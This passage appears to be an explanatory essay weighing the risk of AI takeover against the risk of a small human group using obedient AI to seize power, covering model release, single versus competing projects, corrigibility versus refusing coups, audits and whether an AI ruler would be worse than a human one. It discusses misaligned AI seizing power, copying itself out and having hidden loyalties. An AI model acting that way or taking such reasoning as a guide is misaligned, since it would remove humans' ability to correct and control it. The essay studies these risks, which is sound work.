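The institute also asked experts how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. With no assumption about the speed of AI progress, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. So experts expect rapid progress to increase the danger of both mass death and authoritarian rule. This is not a forecast of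 extreme power concentration, though, because an authoritarian government can still depend on a large party and a human army.

### Obedient AI and the people it obeys

Reducing one of these dangers may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a dilemma about AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AI may take power for itself, while an aligned one will help its operators, who may want to rule everyone else. If an AI could overpower humanity for its own purposes, it could also do so for its operators.

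An AI can be aligned with one person, a company or everybody, so the dilemma does not follow simply from what "alignment" means. An AI aligned only with its owner gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but one aligned with the interests of all people would have no reason to help one of them dominate the rest. In principle, people could therefore avoid both dangers.

Many of the methods that make AI obedient to good people also make it obedient to bad ones. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a criminal, and that a small amount of further training can undo harmlessness. The developers of one such method, in which an AI model gives the feedback used in training, warned that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

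Alignment is also a matter of degree. An AI with only limited goals might have little reason to take over and still be too unreliable to help someone with a long plot. But a partly aligned AI could pose both dangers if it were obedient enough to help someone carry out one terrible attack, yet not obedient enough to stay under control.

The risks of a coup and of an AI takeover also depend on whether an AI keeps up with changes in what its operator wants. A would-be dictator has to revise the plan as opponents react, so an AI that shares only the operator's original goals is less useful for a coup. But once the operator's wishes change, that AI is misaligned with the operator, which brings back the risk of an AI takeover.

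A simple calculation shows how one risk can rise while the total falls. It uses nonplus's 23% estimate for extreme power concentration, which assumes that superintelligence arrives and that people solve the alignment problem. If superintelligence arrives and solved alignment is the only alternative to AI takeover, the chance of concentration is 23% of the probability that AI does not take over. The takeover figures in the table are invented.

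| | AI takeover (invented) | Concentration (23% of the rest) | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before better alignment | 30% | 16.1% | 46.1% |
| After better alignment | 10% | 20.7% | 30.7% |

Better alignment raises the risk of concentrated power by 4.6 percentage points because people control superintelligence in more futures. But it lowers the combined risk of AI takeover and concentrated power by 15.4 points, because most of those futures don't end with a tiny group in charge.

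The calculation's main simplification is to assume that people can avoid AI takeover only by solving alignment. They could also avoid it by not building superintelligence or by closely guarding systems they don't trust, and the 23% estimate doesn't apply to those cases. The calculation also keeps the 23% fixed. If researchers reduced the risk of takeover by making AI perfectly obedient to its owners, the chance of concentration of power might rise. If it rose above about 40%, the combined risk would be higher than before.

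Assuming that AI doesn't take over, team members at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios, variously guess a 2% to 20% chance that the head of an AI company will become dictator. Nonplus's figure of 8% for company leaders is within that range.

### Remedies that clash

People who fear concentrated power often want developers to publish their models, so that no company or government has the best AI to itself. LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, which prevents anyone from gaining a lasting and decisive advantage. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think publishing a model carries the highest risk of catastrophic misuse of any form of release, because anyone can then remove its safety training.

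Nobody can recall a published model, whereas a government can lift a restriction later, though it may not want to. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An order like this can keep a capable model away from foreign attackers, but it also lets one government decide who in the world may use the model. The conflict is smaller for models that would do little harm in anyone's hands. For the most dangerous models, sharing access with auditors and several branches of government won't satisfy people who distrust all of them.

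The number of developers involves a similar trade-off. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave competition among AI developers and states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or about 7% with practical precautions. A single project under government supervision could take more time over safety because it would have no domestic rival, but the lack of a rival would also make it easier for the project's leaders to seize power.

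Suppose a single project cut the chance of AI takeover in the earlier calculation from 30% to 20%. If the chance of concentration in the remaining cases stayed at 23%, the combined risk would fall from 46.1% to 38.4%. If that chance rose to 40% because one project was easier to capture, the combined risk would rise to 52%. These figures are also invented, but they show that a single project could make AI takeover less likely and still increase the combined risk.

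People also disagree about whether to race. Those who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world have a reason to build it before a hostile country does, while those who expect it to escape control have a reason to stop everyone from building it. Fear of coups could strengthen the case for slowing down. In presenting their report, Davidson and colleagues suggested that the risk of a coup might persuade people who see little evidence of misalignment, and that slowing down for this reason would serve many of the same goals as slowing down because of misalignment.

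The positions also conflict over what an AI system should do when its operators give it an unlawful order. People who fear AI takeover want systems that accept correction, and people who fear coups want systems that refuse to take part in one. A system could do both if it refused only by stopping work and did not otherwise resist its operators. But someone planning a coup might then retrain the system until it obeyed, so this solution works only if no one person can order the retraining.

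### Remedies that serve several purposes

Outside audits help against both misalignment and a small group seizing power, since the same audit might find an unintended goal or a hidden loyalty in a model. 80,000 Hours considers both audits of this kind and better security inside AI companies fairly practicable. Good security makes it harder to steal or secretly alter a model, and may also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere.

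A rule that several people must approve any military or police use of force by AI would restrain a misaligned system as well as a president acting alone. Limits like this would also appeal to many who hold the reinforcement view, because they would restrain existing governments. But they could slow an army down in battle, so governments may refuse to adopt them unless their rivals do too.

Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a worrying test result or given an executive private access to its strongest model. Some, like Jacob Coxon, resign and warn the public, but others may stay silent unless the law protects them from being fired or sued. This protection is most useful while companies still employ people who could speak up.

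Nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration, as 80,000 Hours argues, but the people who would have to introduce safeguards are also a possible source of the danger. The experts in the Delphi study held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible for dealing with AI's risks. An inspector offers little protection against a president or company head who can dismiss them.

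### Would a human ruler be better than an AI ruler?

The balance between these risks also depends on how bad each outcome would be. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) questions the common assumption that a human dictator would be the lesser evil because even a bad person has human needs and feelings. Davidson, who also led the report on coups, argues that current AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than people. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors, and people still benefit from them. Developers can try to avoid rewarding such behaviour in training, and they can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

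Davidson sees two weaknesses in this argument. Future models will be trained much more on economically valuable tasks and proportionally less on behaving well, so they may be less kind than today's. The comparison also looks worse for AI once we know that it has taken over, because a system that seizes power against its developers' wishes is one whose training has failed. The good behaviour of ordinary models is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave.

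A person who manages to take over the world is likely to be far more ruthless than average, and may enjoy revenge. An AI might destroy people to take their land and energy, but it would have no obvious reason to humiliate them. A human tyrant might keep enemies alive to make them suffer.

Still, a human ruler has reasons to keep the Earth fit for people, and would probably want some of them around. The ruler might also have friends or children, respond to pleading, or die and leave power to someone better. An AI ruler might lack all of these connections to us. But a better successor is less likely than under past tyrants, because advanced AI might extend the human ruler's life or enforce the ruler's wishes after death.

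One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought human takeover would be better on average, though with considerable uncertainty. But averages may be the wrong comparison, according to the same discussion, because extra alignment work matters only where people would otherwise narrowly fail to solve the problem. The useful comparison is therefore between narrow failure and narrow success. An AI that people narrowly failed to align might still share many human values, which would make its rule less terrible than that of a completely alien system. If they narrowly succeeded, the people in control might be ordinary executives or officials rather than tyrants.

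In the earlier calculation, better alignment cut the chance of AI takeover by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of concentration of power by 4.6. By this rough estimate, alignment work is harmful only if rule by a small group is more than about 4.3 times as bad as AI takeover. Someone who expects the human ruler to be a sadistic dictator and the AI to be fairly kind could believe this, but someone who expects AI takeover to kill everyone would find it much harder to believe.
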